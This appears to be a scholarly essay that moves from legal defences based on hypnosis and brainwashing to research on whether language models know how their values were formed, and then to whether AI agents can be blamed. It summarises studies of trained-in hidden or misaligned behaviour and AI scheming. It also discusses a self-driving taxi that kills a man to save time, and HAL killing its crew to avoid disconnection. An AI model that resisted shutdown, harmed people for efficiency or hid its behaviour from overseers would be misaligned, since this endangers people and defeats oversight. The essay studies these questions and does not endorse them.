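A few defendants have claimed in court that someone else made them want to commit a crime. Whether that claim can succeed depends on how it relates to what the prosecutor must prove and to the defences the court accepts.

### Acts, guilty minds and defences

To convict someone of a serious crime in England or the United States, the prosecutor must normally prove a voluntary act and a guilty mind. A voluntary act is, roughly, a movement that comes from the person's own effort or decision, so a man who hits a nurse during an epileptic fit has not acted voluntarily. The guilty mind, which lawyers call mens rea, is the state of mind that the crime's definition requires, such as an intention to kill. A person can have a guilty mind without having bad values. For example, a woman who kills her dying husband out of pity intends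 to kill him, so she has the guilty mind for murder.

Someone who committed a criminal act with a guilty mind may still have a defence. Insanity traditionally covers people who, because of a mental disease, did not know what they were doing or that it was wrong. Duress covers people who broke the law because somebody threatened them with death or serious injury, if a reasonable person might also have given in.

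A defendant's choice of plea can matter a great deal, because a defendant whom a jury finds insane may spend years in a hospital, while one it finds did not act voluntarily can usually go home. In *McClain v. State* (1997), the Supreme Court of Indiana treated the two pleas as separate. It let a man who blamed a sleep disorder for his violence argue, without pleading insanity, that he had not acted voluntarily.

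### The rule on hypnosis

The American Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers and judges, drafted the *Model Penal Code* as a model for state legislatures. Section 2.01 excludes "conduct during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion" from voluntary acts, along with convulsions and movements during sleep. Hawaii excludes the same things, according to the official commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS 0702 0201*, and Montana has a similar rule. If Nora had broken the law on the hypnotist's cue in one of these states, she would have a complete defence.

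It is odd to class hypnotised people with sleepwalkers, since they can hold a conversation and give reasons for what they do. Hoctor (2009), in *The Influence of Hypnosis on Criminal Liability*, explains that the drafters of the Model Penal Code thought hypnotised people too dependent and helpless to be criminally liable. The legal scholar Deborah Denno has traced this idea to psychoanalytic writing, mostly from the 1940s to the 1960s. Paul Robinson and two colleagues object that the Code gives a complete defence without any inquiry into how badly hypnosis affected the particular defendant. The objection is serious because laboratory subjects differ so much, and because Murray (1966), in *Will the Hypnotized Person Commit a Crime?*, found no definitive evidence that hypnosis could force anyone to act against their morals.

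The words "resulting from" also seem too broad. If Orne's biology student had stolen a book about seals, the theft would in a sense have resulted from hypnotic suggestion, but it would be strange to treat the theft like a convulsion. The rule makes more sense if it covers only conduct the hypnotist commanded.

The rule does not depend on whether the person remembers the hypnotist, so Nora would have the same defence if she remembered the whole session. But what she knew beforehand might count against her. Hoctor thinks a hypnotised person could still be liable for what he did earlier. An obvious case would be someone who let a hypnotist work on him knowing what the hypnotist planned.

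The defence has hardly helped anyone in practice. Hoctor cites several American courts that accepted it in principle, but reports that none had yet upheld it. No English court had faced the question. The Supreme Court of Canada did once exclude a confession because a police officer had inadvertently hypnotised the suspect. A court can more easily make allowances for hypnosis when that means excluding evidence than when it means acquitting a killer.

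### The Copenhagen murders

On 29 March 1951, Palle Hardrup walked into a bank in Copenhagen, fired at the ceiling and told the staff to fill his bag with money. When the cashier hesitated, Hardrup shot and killed him and then the manager. He cycled to a nearby building, sat on the stairs and went quietly with the police. He admitted the shootings but said a guardian spirit had made him do it.

In *Hypnosemordene*, a podcast from Denmark's National Museum, Lindblad discusses the case with Frederik Strand, the head of the police museum. A psychiatrist first diagnosed Hardrup with paranoid schizophrenia. Early in 1952, Hardrup changed his story and said that the guardian spirit was really Bjørn Schouw Nielsen, an older man he had met in prison. Both had been jailed for serving the German occupiers during the war, and they had spent their nights in prison practising yoga and hypnotising each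 other. A new psychiatric report concluded that Hardrup did not have schizophrenia and that Schouw Nielsen had influenced him, partly by hypnosis. At the trial, police officers stood between the two men in case Schouw Nielsen could control Hardrup by looking at him.

In 1954 the court sentenced Schouw Nielsen to life imprisonment, although he had not been in the bank. It sentenced Hardrup to indefinite detention. Schouw Nielsen complained to the European human rights bodies that his trial was unfair. The Committee of Ministers, in *Nielsen against Denmark* (1961), recorded that the Danish courts had punished him for planning and instigating the crimes and an earlier robbery "by various means including hypnosis". It found no violation of his rights, but it did not have to decide whether the hypnosis had worked.

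These verdicts differ from what we would expect under the Model Penal Code. If Hardrup had performed no voluntary act, he would have been Schouw Nielsen's instrument, and an American court could have treated Schouw Nielsen as the killer. The Danish court instead held Schouw Nielsen responsible for getting Hardrup to commit the crimes, and detained Hardrup until he was safe to release. This detention resembles the quarantine that Pereboom proposes.

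Paul Reiter, a psychiatrist who examined Hardrup, thought a hypnotised person would kill only if the act seemed morally justified to him. Reiter believed that Schouw Nielsen had worked on Hardrup from their time in prison until Hardrup came to see murder as acceptable and even inevitable. This makes Hardrup less like Nora and more like Owen after the technician's visit. So the best-known case of murder by hypnosis may have been a case of changed values.

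It may also have been neither. Schouw Nielsen admitted hypnotising Hardrup, but denied that he had done so to cause the robbery or that he could have caused it that way. He accepted only a moral responsibility, because he had told Hardrup that the political party they were founding needed money. Strand thinks Hardrup's motive was to get money for the party. He also finds it strange that people came to see Hardrup as an innocent, since Hardrup had served in the hated auxiliary police under the occupation and had been in gunfights before. Denmark's Medico-Legal Council at first could neither confirm nor reject Reiter's theory, but later accepted that hypnosis had played a part. Hoctor reports that the evidence from this and similar cases is also weak because it came from hypnotists who had questioned the supposed victims afterwards.

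### Patricia Hearst

In February 1974 a small armed group called the Symbionese Liberation Army kidnapped Patricia Hearst, the 19-year-old heiress to a newspaper fortune, and kept her blindfolded in a closet. By the end of March she had persuaded her captors to let her join them. Two weeks later, under the name Tania, she helped them rob a bank. In May she fired a machine gun outside a sports shop to free one of them. She later turned down a chance to go home, and the police did not catch her until September 1975. Ferzan reports in *Patty Hearst Reconsidered* that while in hiding, Hearst called her change a "political development" and scoffed at the idea that she had been brainwashed.

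At her 1976 trial for the bank robbery, Hearst gave a different account, of fear, captivity and rape. Her lawyer, F. Lee Bailey, had to rely on duress because the law had no defence of brainwashing. His expert witnesses included the psychiatrists Louis Jolyon West and Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied the treatment of American prisoners in the Korean War, and Martin Orne, the hypnosis researcher. Orne testified that he had given Hearst chances to exaggerate and she had not taken them. Harry Kozol, a psychiatrist for the prosecution, described her as a rebel in search of a cause. The prosecutors also emphasised that she had carried a keepsake from one of the men she accused of rape for over a year. This was weak evidence, since a captive can become attached to someone who has abused her.

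The jury convicted her, and she received a seven-year prison sentence. President Carter commuted the sentence after she had spent less than two years in custody, and President Clinton pardoned her in 2001.

The testimony of Bailey's experts did not fit well with his defence of duress. A woman under duress robs a bank because she fears what her captors will do if she refuses. If she has come to share their aims, she would rob it without being threatened. A defendant could have been terrified at first and converted later, but the more completely she was converted, the less a duress defence helps her. The excuse that Frankfurt allows for "disruptive intruders" also becomes weaker the more completely she was converted.

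We also don't know what the jurors thought about conversion. They may have thought it was no excuse, or that it had never happened. Ferzan quotes the writer Jeffrey Toobin, who believes Hearst acted rationally throughout and became whatever her surroundings rewarded. She changed back soon after her arrest, once she had met her lawyer. This would matter on Mele's 1995 account, because someone who gives up her new values as soon as it suits her could presumably have given them up earlier. But perhaps Hearst could not have done so until she was away from the people who encouraged them.

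### Lee Boyd Malvo

In October 2002, 17-year-old Lee Boyd Malvo and John Allen Muhammad, whom he treated as a father, killed ten people in sniper attacks around Washington. Virginia tried Malvo in late 2003 for the murder of one of the victims, Linda Franklin, and sought the death penalty. His lawyers pleaded insanity, arguing that Muhammad had taken in a neglected boy, trained him to shoot and taught him to share Muhammad's hatreds until he had no independent judgement left.

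To use this defence, the lawyers had to argue that Malvo could no longer understand that his acts were wrong, not just that someone else had formed his values. A defence psychiatrist, Neil Blumberg, testified that Malvo had a dissociative disorder and could not tell right from wrong. Prosecution experts said that he was sane. Their disagreement resembles the dispute about whether JoJo was really unable to see that torture is wrong.

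The jury convicted Malvo of capital murder but chose life imprisonment over execution. Muhammad's influence or Malvo's age may have persuaded some jurors to spare him, but the verdict did not include reasons. In 2020 Virginia allowed people imprisoned for crimes they committed as juveniles to seek parole after 20 years. This gave Malvo a chance of release because of his age at the time of the crimes, regardless of Muhammad's influence.

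### Whose guilty mind?

In *Ascription of Criminal States of Mind* (1978), Delgado proposed a new defence for people like Hearst, who seem to meet every condition for guilt because they act voluntarily and mean to do what they do. Delgado argued that the guilty mind is not really theirs. Their captors had the criminal purpose and implanted it in them, so the law should ascribe it to the captors. Delgado also offered criteria for deciding when this had happened.

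The idea that an intention is transferred from one person to another is misleading. If I talk you into hating my neighbour, I still hate him and now you do too. Similarly, Hearst's intention to rob the bank would be no less real if her captors had intended it too. Delgado must also claim that an implanted intention does not belong to the person who has it. A historicist such as Mele might accept this for some victims, but Frankfurt and Talbert would not.

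Dressler (1979), in *Professor Delgado's Brainwashing Defense*, replied that the proposal would move the law towards determinism. Criminal courts assume that people choose what they do, even though something caused them to be the way they are. As Ferzan summarises his argument, the new defence would be too broad, because it would excuse someone who killed polluters because somebody had indoctrinated him with concern for the environment. It would also be too narrow, because if implanted beliefs excuse people, it is arbitrary to leave out beliefs that come from poverty or childhood abuse. Dressler concluded that a person is not excused for acting on a belief just because something caused him to have it.

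Ferzan also compares Hearst with Angela DeAngelis, one of her fellow robbers, who had been a head cheerleader in suburban New Jersey. At college DeAngelis joined a theatre group that performed in prisons and on street corners, and she became more political. She then moved to San Francisco, where she met other radicals. Ferzan asks why DeAngelis's beliefs should be any more her own than Hearst's were.

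This objection can be answered, but the answer saves only part of Delgado's proposal. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, whom Ferzan cites, thought Hearst deserved a defence because she had lacked a fair chance to fit her new beliefs into her character or to reject them. DeAngelis, unlike Hearst, was not locked in a closet, and she had years in which she could have argued with her new friends or left them. A rule like Moore's would exclude her and most people with a bad childhood, so it would not commit the courts to determinism. But it would help Hearst less the longer she stayed free, and she was free for well over a year after the bank robbery. Dressler was willing to allow some mitigation for people like her, but not a full excuse.

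Ferzan is more interested in whether it was fair to punish Hearst after she had stopped being Tania. McKenna faced the same question about Beth after someone reversed her brainwashing. Under ordinary criminal law, a defendant normally remains liable for an old crime however much she has changed, so the question does not arise.

### Recent cases and proposals

In 2021 the International Criminal Court convicted Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, of war crimes and crimes against humanity. The army had abducted him when he was about nine and raised him as a fighter. His lawyers argued that he had a mental disease and had acted under duress, and the judges rejected both defences. But they took the abduction into account when they sentenced him to 25 years. Ongwen knew who had taken him and what they had taught him, and the judges did not treat that knowledge as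 a reason to give his childhood less weight.

Indoctrination has little standing as a defence because traditional theories of excuse require something to have been wrong with the offender's understanding or control when he committed the crime, and an indoctrinated person may have nothing wrong with either (Robinson 2011, *Are We Responsible for Who We Are?*). Robinson thinks a deprived background would not usually be enough for an indoctrination defence, but it might be if it had forced on the offender beliefs and values that drove him towards the crime and that nobody could reasonably have expected him to resist. On this view, Robert Harris's lawyers would have had to show what his childhood had done to him, as well as how terrible it was.

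Robinson and Holcomb (2021), in *Indoctrination and Social Influence as a Defense to Crime*, draft a statutory defence based on five questions. One of their examples is Richard Tenneson, a Minnesota farm boy who volunteered for the Korean War. By their account, his captors used abuse and rewards to make him such a committed communist that he refused to go home when the war ended. Much of what soldiers like him did was treason, but they report that the American public opposed punishing them. If so, many people are more lenient about implanted values than the law is. They may also be more lenient towards a patriotic young soldier than towards a young man whom a terrorist group had converted by the same methods.

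*Should American Criminal Law Recognize Coercive Indoctrination as a Mitigating Factor?*, a chapter published in 2026, defends a position between Delgado's and the courts'. It concerns people who commit serious crimes because they were coercively indoctrinated into believing that doing so is right overall. It argues that they rarely deserve a full excuse, because they typically knew better, but that they are less responsible because the implanted beliefs compete with what they know about morality and the law. The argument works best for someone who had learned before his indoctrination that killing was wrong. Someone who grew up in a violent cult might never have learned this, and he would then need an excuse more like JoJo's.

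### Law and blame

On paper, American law distinguishes Nora from Ray much as the argument about hypnosis did. A person may have a complete defence if a command bypassed her choice, while someone who acts on changed values is normally guilty, and the change can at most reduce the sentence. None of these rules makes a defence depend on not knowing where a value came from. Hearst and Malvo both knew who had influenced them, and forgetting would not have improved their legal defences.

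We should be careful about drawing moral conclusions from these cases. Courts reject some excuses because they are too easy to fake, and it is harder for a juror to check whether a defendant's beliefs were implanted than whether someone was pointing a gun at her. That is a reason not to accept the plea in court, but it does not show that a defendant who is telling the truth is to blame. Courts also have to protect the public, as the Danish court did when it detained Hardrup. A verdict also has to be guilty or not guilty, even though blame comes in degrees. A juror at Malvo's trial could have thought him far less to blame than Muhammad and still voted to convict him of murder, because the only way to act on that belief was to vote against executing him.

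## What do AI systems know about how their values were formed?

Hearst and Malvo could say who had influenced them, but it is less clear what we can learn by asking a language model where its values came from. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their values largely from people, who often shape those values deliberately.

### What it means for a model to have values

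Suppose a chatbot refuses to help someone write a cruel message and suggests a kinder one, and does much the same if the request is in French or part of a story. We can say it values kindness if we mean only that it has a stable disposition to favour certain outcomes and reasons, whether or not it feels anything.

A disposition is stable only if it carries over to new situations. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a test of this. The researchers trained models to believe, for example, that they were worthless or incapable, while telling each model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When the models were later given other roles, the shift was still 44% to 88% as large as in the original role. The training also affected unrelated tasks. The "incapable" versions could answer about as many questions correctly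 as the "capable" ones, but when "I don't know" was an option, they chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both could answer. Beliefs about oneself are not values, but training could plausibly make a value carry over in the same way.

### How training forms them

A model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it continues a text. In pretraining, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next word in a large collection of writing. The model can then write like a kind teacher or a bully, since both appear in the collection. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of the replies they want. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's own replies, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

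In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) used both methods to train a small model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. For training on examples, Agarwal automatically replaced the banned ingredients in recipes the model had written. None of these examples mentioned a ban. For reinforcement learning, Agarwal scored each recipe by how many of the five ingredients it left out. With either method, the share of dishes for which the model avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%.

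Neither method leaves a record in the model. Each adjustment changes the weights slightly, and later adjustments change them again, so the finished model contains only their combined result. A cook may remember the day his mother told him to stop using butter, but Agarwal's model has no such memory of its training. Its training may have included articles about how developers train models, but these would give it only general knowledge, much as a person can know how vaccines work without remembering being vaccinated.

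Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct part of the history of an AI system's values. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that nobody can say why a particular sentence is in a pretraining collection, whereas someone decided to include every sentence in a set of fine-tuning examples. Ray's contempt may also have both accidental and deliberate sources.

Even someone who had read all the training text might not find the source of a value. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) describes recent work suggesting that many examples, each with a weak effect in the same direction, can together pass on the trait. If so, a model could come to favour owls, for instance, even though no example in its training data looked like a reason to favour them.

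### Three things a model might know

A model could have correct information about what it tends to do, what produced that tendency, or what documents say about models like it, without having correct information about the other two. For example, Agarwal's model avoids butter because of Agarwal's training, and an article might one day report that models of this kind avoid butter.

A chatbot can describe itself accurately without introspecting. If it says "My developers trained me to be kind", it may be right about its behaviour and its history, but only because its training data included a press release that said so. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a model's description of its internal state as introspection only if the description is accurate and depends on that state, so that it would have changed if the state had been different. A model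 that correctly calls itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, does not meet this requirement if it does so only because it learned to in training.

### Describing a trained tendency

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models can describe behaviour they have learned from examples, even though nobody has described it to them. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated Betley's three tests on Gemma and Qwen models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained one model to prefer risky gambles to a safe reward, another to write insecure code, and others to get a person to say a certain word without noticing the manipulation. They then asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. The share of answers that counted as self-aware was 100% for gambling, 82% to 85% for insecure code and 56% to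 72% for the word game.

In one question, the researchers told the model that they had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and asked which way. The model therefore had to identify only the tendency, not its cause. Bozoukov and colleagues also got similar results without changing the weights, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations, the temporary values it computes while it runs. The self-descriptions therefore seem to depend on the model's present state, regardless of how that state was produced. Nothing in these tests suggests that a model could tell whether its preference for risk came from training or from the added numbers.

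Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models' self-descriptions change when their behaviour does. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in other ways, such as by leading it to give dangerous advice. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. They scored the models' harmfulness from 0 to 1 and had the models rate themselves on traits such as whether they were good or evil. Higher numbers meant worse on both measures.

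| Models trained on | Harmfulness after bad training | Self-rating after bad training | Harmfulness after retraining | Self-rating after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Before this training, the models' self-ratings were close to zero. But a model that has learned to give wrong answers might also give a wrong answer when someone asks whether it is good or evil, which would raise its self-rating without any self-knowledge. This explanation fits the code models less well, because their self-ratings also rose even though nobody trained them to answer questions wrongly. The harmfulness scores used the worst of ten replies, so we can't compare them directly with the self-ratings. Still, after retraining, the smaller models' self-ratings improved more than their behaviour did, so a model can apparently describe itself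 as reformed while it still gives harmful replies.

Training can also make a tendency harder for a model to describe. Agarwal asked the recipe model to list what it would use in a dish, and then what else a traditional chef would use that it would avoid. Before training, it named an average of 0.48 of the five banned ingredients. After training, the average fell to 0.16 if the model had learned from examples and 0.07 if it had learned from scores. But when Agarwal asked only which ingredients it would personally use, its answers predicted its later recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for guesses based on how often it avoided each ingredient.

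So the model could indicate what it would do but could hardly list what it had learned to avoid. It had also become much less likely to mention that ordinary chefs use these ingredients, which would have made them harder to list. A foreman who had forgotten that other foremen were patient might likewise struggle to say how he differed from them. This was a small study of one model, and larger models may do better.

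There is some evidence that some AI models can describe preferences they learned in training. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports on models that learned to make choices according to a character's randomly generated preferences. Models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights learned to choose well, but their scores for describing the preferences faithfully were negative. One version of a model with 32 billion weights scored 0.83 for faithfulness, although the researchers had not trained it to describe the preferences.

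### Describing ordinary behaviour

In most of these experiments, the researchers trained one conspicuous tendency into a model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) examined a wider range of behaviour, including lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to a user who wrongly objects to a correct answer. They measured how often each of 12 models did these things in different situations and asked the models to predict the results. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

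When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions about themselves and their actual behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But their predictions about capable AI agents in general matched their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves matched it better still, at 0.35. For behaviours that are harmful when frequent, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 0.15 on average. More advanced models did not predict their own behaviour detectably better.

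Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's account of itself is mostly a theory of AI assistants in general, with a flattering bias. Nisbett and Wilson concluded something similar about people. Blandfort and Pawar note that pretraining supplies a lot of text about AI assistants, but nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies, which fits their conclusion.

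These results are consistent with Betley's. Training a model only on risky choices may push it so strongly towards risk that its answers to questions about risk change too. A model that gives in to objections more often about history than about chemistry shows this pattern across hundreds of conversations, and it need not represent the pattern while producing any one of them. Most people would also find it easier to say that they like gambling than to estimate how often they give in to colleagues on different subjects. So there is better evidence that models can describe a strong, uniform tendency than that they can describe their values in detail.

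Extra training can help models describe their own behaviour, within limits. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) presents an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its hidden behaviour, such as giving harmful advice only on a particular topic. The add-on detected all seven behaviours tested, while an earlier method missed some and reported false ones. But it needs the fine-tuning data, so people have to supply the history that the model lacks. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour and found that the training changed that behaviour, so a model's improved description might be of how it behaved before the training.

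### Would a model notice interference?

If someone had tampered with Owen's values, he might have noticed that he had changed. Lindsey tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect a similar kind of interference. He recorded the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. The model was told that a "thought" might be injected this way and asked whether it detected one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, an ability Lindsey calls "highly unreliable".

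Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on large models from the Qwen and Llama families. The results varied with where in the network they injected the concept. Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of usable trials but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" about three-quarters of the time.

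Lederman and Mahowald think the models can detect that something unusual has happened without knowing what, and then guess. But some of the apparent detection may be a tendency to answer yes. At one setting, in 29% of usable trials, Qwen also reported feeling as though it had hands. The researchers found that injection reports were still more frequent than such false claims at the settings they trusted most, so some of the detection is probably real. Detecting an injection would still be far from knowing where a value came from, because an injection disturbs a model that is otherwise working normally, whereas training determines how the model normally works.

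The ability to detect injections also comes from training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares versions of an open model saved after successive stages of training. After pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, the model could not tell real injections from trials without one. It could after the next stage, which trained it on pairs of replies with one marked as better. When the researchers removed an internal pattern associated with refusing requests from another model, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that learning to refuse had also taught the model to deny having thoughts. A model's answer that it notices nothing may therefore partly be another trained reply.

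Lindsey also inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense. The model later called the word an accident. But when he also added the activations for "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation, the model claimed the word was intentional. The Swedish voters similarly defended answers that researchers had secretly changed. As with Christman's revolutionary, more thorough interference made the result harder to disown.

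### What developers tell their models

Models can also learn about their origins from documents. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of Claude's values. The text was not in the instructions Anthropic places before each conversation. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training, and in January 2026 Anthropic published the full document as Claude's constitution.

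The model could have reproduced the text without any record of having been trained on it, just as someone can recite a nursery rhyme without remembering who taught it to them. Until Askell confirmed the story, outsiders also had to consider whether the model had made the document up.

In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith credit several Claude models with contributing to the document. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude also uses the constitution to write training material, including conversations and rankings of possible replies, which can help train later versions. A model trained on this material gets some of its values from an earlier model that already had similar ones.

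The constitution tells Claude that its character emerged through training, and adds that everyone's character comes from somewhere. It also says that Anthropic does not treat Claude's endorsement of the document as strong evidence that the document is right, because training on it shaped the endorsement. That caution seems correct. An outside summary, also called *Claude's Constitution*, describes a test in which Anthropic gave four models the full text and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed it. Claude Mythos Preview answered yes in its opening sentence every time. We would expect successful training to produce this result whether or not the document was any good, so the answers do little to support the document, just as Owen's approval of his contempt did little to support the contempt.

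OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a way to make intended behaviour explicit so that users, researchers and the public can read and debate it. OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec but does not claim that they follow it perfectly. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how closely they follow it. Anthropic puts more emphasis on Claude learning and understanding its constitution, and OpenAI on the Spec as a public standard. A model that had fully learned either document could state what its developer was aiming for, but would still need something like Guo and Wolfe's tests to find out what the training had achieved.

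### Are language models like hypnotised subjects?

*Automatic minds* (Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani, 2025) argues that hypnotised people and language models are deeply alike in that both respond automatically, monitor themselves poorly and depend heavily on immediate cues.

Some of this has been measured, though mostly in separate studies of people and of models. Both can give false accounts of themselves, as Bernheim's patient did about the umbrella and Qwen did when it guessed "apple". Both also respond to cues. Kutsyk and Zieliński's models show some of their hidden behaviours only when a prompt meets a narrow condition, which works much like a hypnotist's cue. Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that many slight, seemingly irrelevant wording choices can together strongly control a model's answer.

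The claim about monitoring is more of a metaphor. Riva and colleagues cite brain scans showing reduced activity under hypnosis in a region that detects conflict, although they add that highly hypnotisable people sometimes show more activity there. A language model has no such region. Riva and colleagues call a prompt a temporary substitute for the brain's supervisory system, but they have not measured a mechanism common to both. The detection that Lindsey and others found also suggests that models have some ability to monitor themselves, as Riva and colleagues partly concede.

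Riva and colleagues also compare hypnosis with scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its overseers do not share. They say that hypnotic suggestions can override a person's moral goals and can take effect later without conscious thought. The evidence that suggestions can override moral goals is weak. Delayed effects can occur in both people and models, but a delayed behaviour doesn't show that a model is scheming. Riva and colleagues themselves call the parallels "functional, not literal", because a hypnotised person has experiences, a sense of self and a lifetime of memories, and in their view a model has none of these.

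As an account of where values come from, the comparison also confuses two kinds of influence. A prompt is somewhat like a hypnotist's suggestion because it comes from outside and acts on a system that already has dispositions. Training is more like Ray's upbringing because it produces those dispositions. The kinds of forgetting also differ. Riva and colleagues describe posthypnotic amnesia as a block on retrieving a memory, which implies that the person still has the memory. A language model never stored a memory of its training, so nobody could help it recover one.

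## Could an artificial agent be excused because its values were designed?

An agent needs an excuse only if it can be blamed in the first place. A washing machine that ruins a shirt is exempt from blame, as a small child is until they grow up. So before asking whether a robot or a chatbot is excused because other people designed its values, we have to ask whether anyone could fairly blame it for anything.

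Most philosophers think designed values could not excuse an artificial agent. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) report that the majority view is that present robots and AI agents are not moral agents, though there is no agreement on exactly what a moral agent needs. Their earlier paper, *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), lists proposed requirements, from having beliefs and desires to feeling empathy and reflecting critically on one's values.

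Robert Sparrow argues that we can hold someone responsible only if it is possible to reward or punish them, and it is hard to make sense of rewarding or punishing a machine that cannot suffer. Raffaele Rodogno argues that understanding what is morally wrong requires having feelings and knowing when they are appropriate. Both may be right about accountability. But a man who could feel no pain would be very hard to punish and could still be ruthless, so Sparrow's argument leaves open whether a machine's act could be attributable to it.

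Hakli and Mäkelä see another limit to arguments based on a capacity that robots lack, since roboticists can answer that they will build that capacity into the next generation.

### Travis and Tesber

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some present and near-future systems are open to one kind of blame. They compare two taxi drivers. One of them, Travis, cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying the traffic rules usually pays, but that breaking them can pay better when nobody is watching. One night he is driving down a narrow lane when he sees a man lying in the road. He cannot drive round him, and stopping or turning back would take time. He runs the man over, because it is dark and his passengers are deep in conversation, so nobody will find out.

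Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal, and it has learned the same things about traffic rules. It detects the man, registers that nobody is watching, works out that driving on is most efficient, and drives on.

Travis is plainly ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues think that Tesber is blameworthy too, in the attributability sense. This kind of blame combines a negative judgement of the agent with disapproval of what it did. It does not include resentment or imply that Tesber deserves punishment. They think it would still serve a purpose, because people could use it to protest against what happened and to start discussing it with one another, if not with the car.

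Altehenger and colleagues rely on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's account of good will, on which caring about something means wanting it for its own sake. On this account, an agent is blameworthy for an act if it acted that way because it lacked such a desire for something good, like not killing people. So Altehenger and colleagues have to show that Tesber has desires at all, that it has no such desire not to kill people, and that this explains what it did.

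Whether Tesber has desires depends on what a desire is. If a desire is a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring about a certain result, Tesber wants profit. Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory is that wanting something for its own sake means having a learning system that treats it as a reward, so that whatever led to it becomes more likely in future. Tesber meets this definition if it learns in this way from the money it makes. It might not have desires if wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure at getting it, though Altehenger and colleagues reply that nobody yet knows which physical systems can have feelings.

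Not every absence explains something. The crops may have failed because the rains did not arrive, but not because aliens did not bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, since that was never going to happen. Altehenger and colleagues therefore count a missing desire as an explanation only if the agent could fairly easily have had it. A dog or a toddler could not easily have had a desire to avoid killing people, so neither is blameworthy for lacking it. Tesber could have had one, because its designers could have given it that desire.

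On this view, the fact that other people chose Tesber's values is part of the case for blaming it, although many people would offer that fact as its excuse. The view also seems to make blame depend on the wrong thing. A second taxi that behaved exactly like Tesber, but ran on older hardware with no room for a further goal, would seem no less ruthless.

Tesber registers that a man is in the way and carries on because stopping would take longer. Anyone who finds it strange to disapprove of a car could say that Tesber is simply a dangerous product. That is true, but it omits this behavior, which distinguishes Tesber from other dangerous products, such as a badly built bridge.

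### HAL's excuses

In 1997 the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?*, an essay about HAL 9000, the computer that runs a Jupiter-bound spacecraft in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL reports a fault in a piece of equipment that turns out to work perfectly. After reading the lips of two astronauts as they discuss disconnecting it, HAL kills four of the five people on board.

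Dennett began with the guilty mind, noting that the law does not require a murderer to feel anything, since killing in cold blood does not make a killer less guilty. But Hakli and Mäkelä report that he thought moral responsibility required higher-order intentionality, which includes having beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires, and that he saw little evidence of it in the machines of his day. In the film, HAL seems to have this ability, since it talks about its own confidence in the mission and later says that it is afraid.

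If HAL can be blamed, we can consider whether the human defences apply to it. Dennett observed that if HAL believed its disconnection would endanger the mission, it faced the kind of dilemma a human officer might face. This would be a justification rather than an excuse, and a weak one, because three of the people HAL killed were in hibernation and posed no threat to it. HAL could plead ignorance if it sincerely believed the equipment was faulty, but this would excuse only the false alarm.

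Arthur C. Clarke's sequel offers another defence of HAL. HAL's makers built it to process information accurately, its superiors then ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew, and the conflict drove it to something like madness. This defence depends on how well HAL's mind was working when it killed, not on HAL's history, because a stray cosmic ray that did the same damage would excuse HAL just as well.

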